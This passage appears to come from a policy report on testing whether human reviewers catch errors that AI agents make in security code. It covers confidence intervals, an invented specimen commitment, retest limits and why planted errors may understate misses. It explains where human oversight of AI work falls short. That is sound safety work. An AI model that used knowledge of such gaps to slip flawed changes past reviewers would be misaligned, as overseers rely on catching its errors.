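(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

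If reviewers find 80 of 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is 71% to 87%, so they could be missing anywhere from 13% to 29% of similar errors. Reviewers with a true rate of only 75% would still find at least 80 of the 100 errors about 15% of the time.

If the plan requires a true rate of at least 80%, the result doesn't show whether the reviewers meet the requirement. The table gives the results that would settle the question.

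| Planted errors | Found, if the rate is clearly above 80% | Found, if the test settles nothing | Found, if the rate is clearly below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 or more | 73 to 87 | 72 or fewer |
| 200 | 172 or more | 149 to 171 | 148 or fewer |
| 400 | 336 or more | 305 to 335 | 304 or fewer |

If evaluators find 80 of 100 planted errors, a developer that has to show that evaluation works must hold back the release, but the release goes ahead if a critic has to show that evaluation has failed. Planting more errors reduces the proportion of possible results that are inconclusive, but even with 400 planted errors, 31 are still inconclusive.

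The formula also assumes that each error is an independent test. In practice, one reviewer's results tend to be alike, because a careful engineer finds most of the errors she is given and a tired one misses several. If ten reviewers each get ten errors, and the correlation between results from the same reviewer is a modest 0.1, the 100 errors provide only as much information as about 53 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 67% and 89%. A developer should therefore spread the errors across as many of its reviewers as it can.

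### A specimen statement

The following example statement combines an early-warning sign with a duty to show that evaluation works. It is written for a software company whose AI agents change the company's own security software. No company has adopted the statement, and its figures are invented.

| Element | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Task class | Changes of up to 500 lines that AI agents make to the company's security software |
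| Property judged | Whether the change introduces a security hole |
| Evaluator | An engineer with at least a year's experience of this software, who has the test suite but not the agent's explanation of its work |
| Review time | 40 minutes per change, for at most 750 changes a week |
| Planted errors | 200 per test, each with a recorded answer, mixed into ordinary work. Outside specialists write half of them. The company removes every planted error before release. |
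| Minimum detection rate | 80%. An error counts as found only if the reviewer identifies it. |
| Safety margin | Reviewers must find at least 172 of the 200 errors (86%). |
| Test interval | Every three months, and before a new model takes over the work |
| Early warning | If the trend predicts a result below 172 for the next model, the company starts preparing a replacement for human review. |
| Action after a failed test | Human approval stops counting as a safeguard for these changes. Agents' changes go into the product only if another check, which the company has tested separately, covers them. |
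| Return to normal | Reviewers must pass a new test with new errors. The company may run one such test a quarter and publishes every result. |

The margin between 80% and 86% allows for chance. If the reviewers' true rate is 90%, they will find fewer than 172 errors only about 3% of the time, so a false alarm is unlikely. If their true rate is exactly 80%, they have about a 2% chance of passing. A company that could repeat the test until it passed would have about a one in six chance over ten attempts, so the statement limits retests.

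Requiring reviewers to identify each error stops them from passing the test by rejecting everything. The company should also record how many good changes they reject, in case they have only become more suspicious.

Reviewing 200 changes for 40 minutes each in the quarterly test would take 133 hours, only 2% of the 6,500 hours that this company's reviewers work in a quarter. Writing realistic errors would probably take longer. Reviewers would see a planted error in about one change in 50, which is rare enough that they can't expect one in everything they read.

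An 80% detection rate isn't high for security software. If one change in a hundred contains a security hole, 750 changes a week contain 7.5 on average, and reviewers who find 80% of them let through 1.5 a week, or 78 a year. The company could accept this only if it had other safeguards. An automatic check that caught nine in ten holes would cut that to about eight a year, provided it didn't tend to miss the same ones as the reviewers. A plan should therefore justify its minimum rate by stating which other safeguards would keep a missed error from causing harm.

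### Why planted errors may be easier to find

All of these figures are for planted errors. Reviewers may do worse on real ones, although the bugs McAleese and colleagues planted were harder to catch than known natural bugs.

One reason is that somebody has to think of an error before planting it. Another is that a planted error may not fit its surroundings. If a specialist removes a permission check from finished code, a comment or test that mentions the check may remain, and a reviewer will notice the mismatch. If an agent never understood that the code needed the check, its comments, tests and explanation will all be consistent with the mistake. Planted errors also tend to be in one place, whereas a real error may come from two changes, made weeks apart, each harmless on its own.

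Real errors have also survived more filters than planted ones by the time a person sees them. Suppose an agent's work contains 60 obvious errors, of which engineers would find 95%, and 40 subtle ones, of which they would find half. Engineers who saw all 100 would find 77. Now suppose an automatic reviewer checks the code first and removes 50 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones. Of the 40 that remain, 30 are subtle, and the engineers find 61%. If the company planted errors in the original proportions after the automatic review, it would measure a detection rate of about 77%. It should plant them before the automatic review and count only the ones that reach a person. Training on human approval also filters errors, and there is no equally simple way to put planted errors through it.

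The company can at least find out whether its planted errors are much too easy to catch. Suppose engineers catch 90 real security holes during review in a year, and users, attackers or better tools later reveal another 60 that the engineers had approved. The engineers caught 60% of the known holes. Their true rate can't be higher, because every undiscovered hole is another one they missed. If they caught 86% of planted errors in the same year, the company would know that its test was too easy and that human review of this code was already below its minimum.
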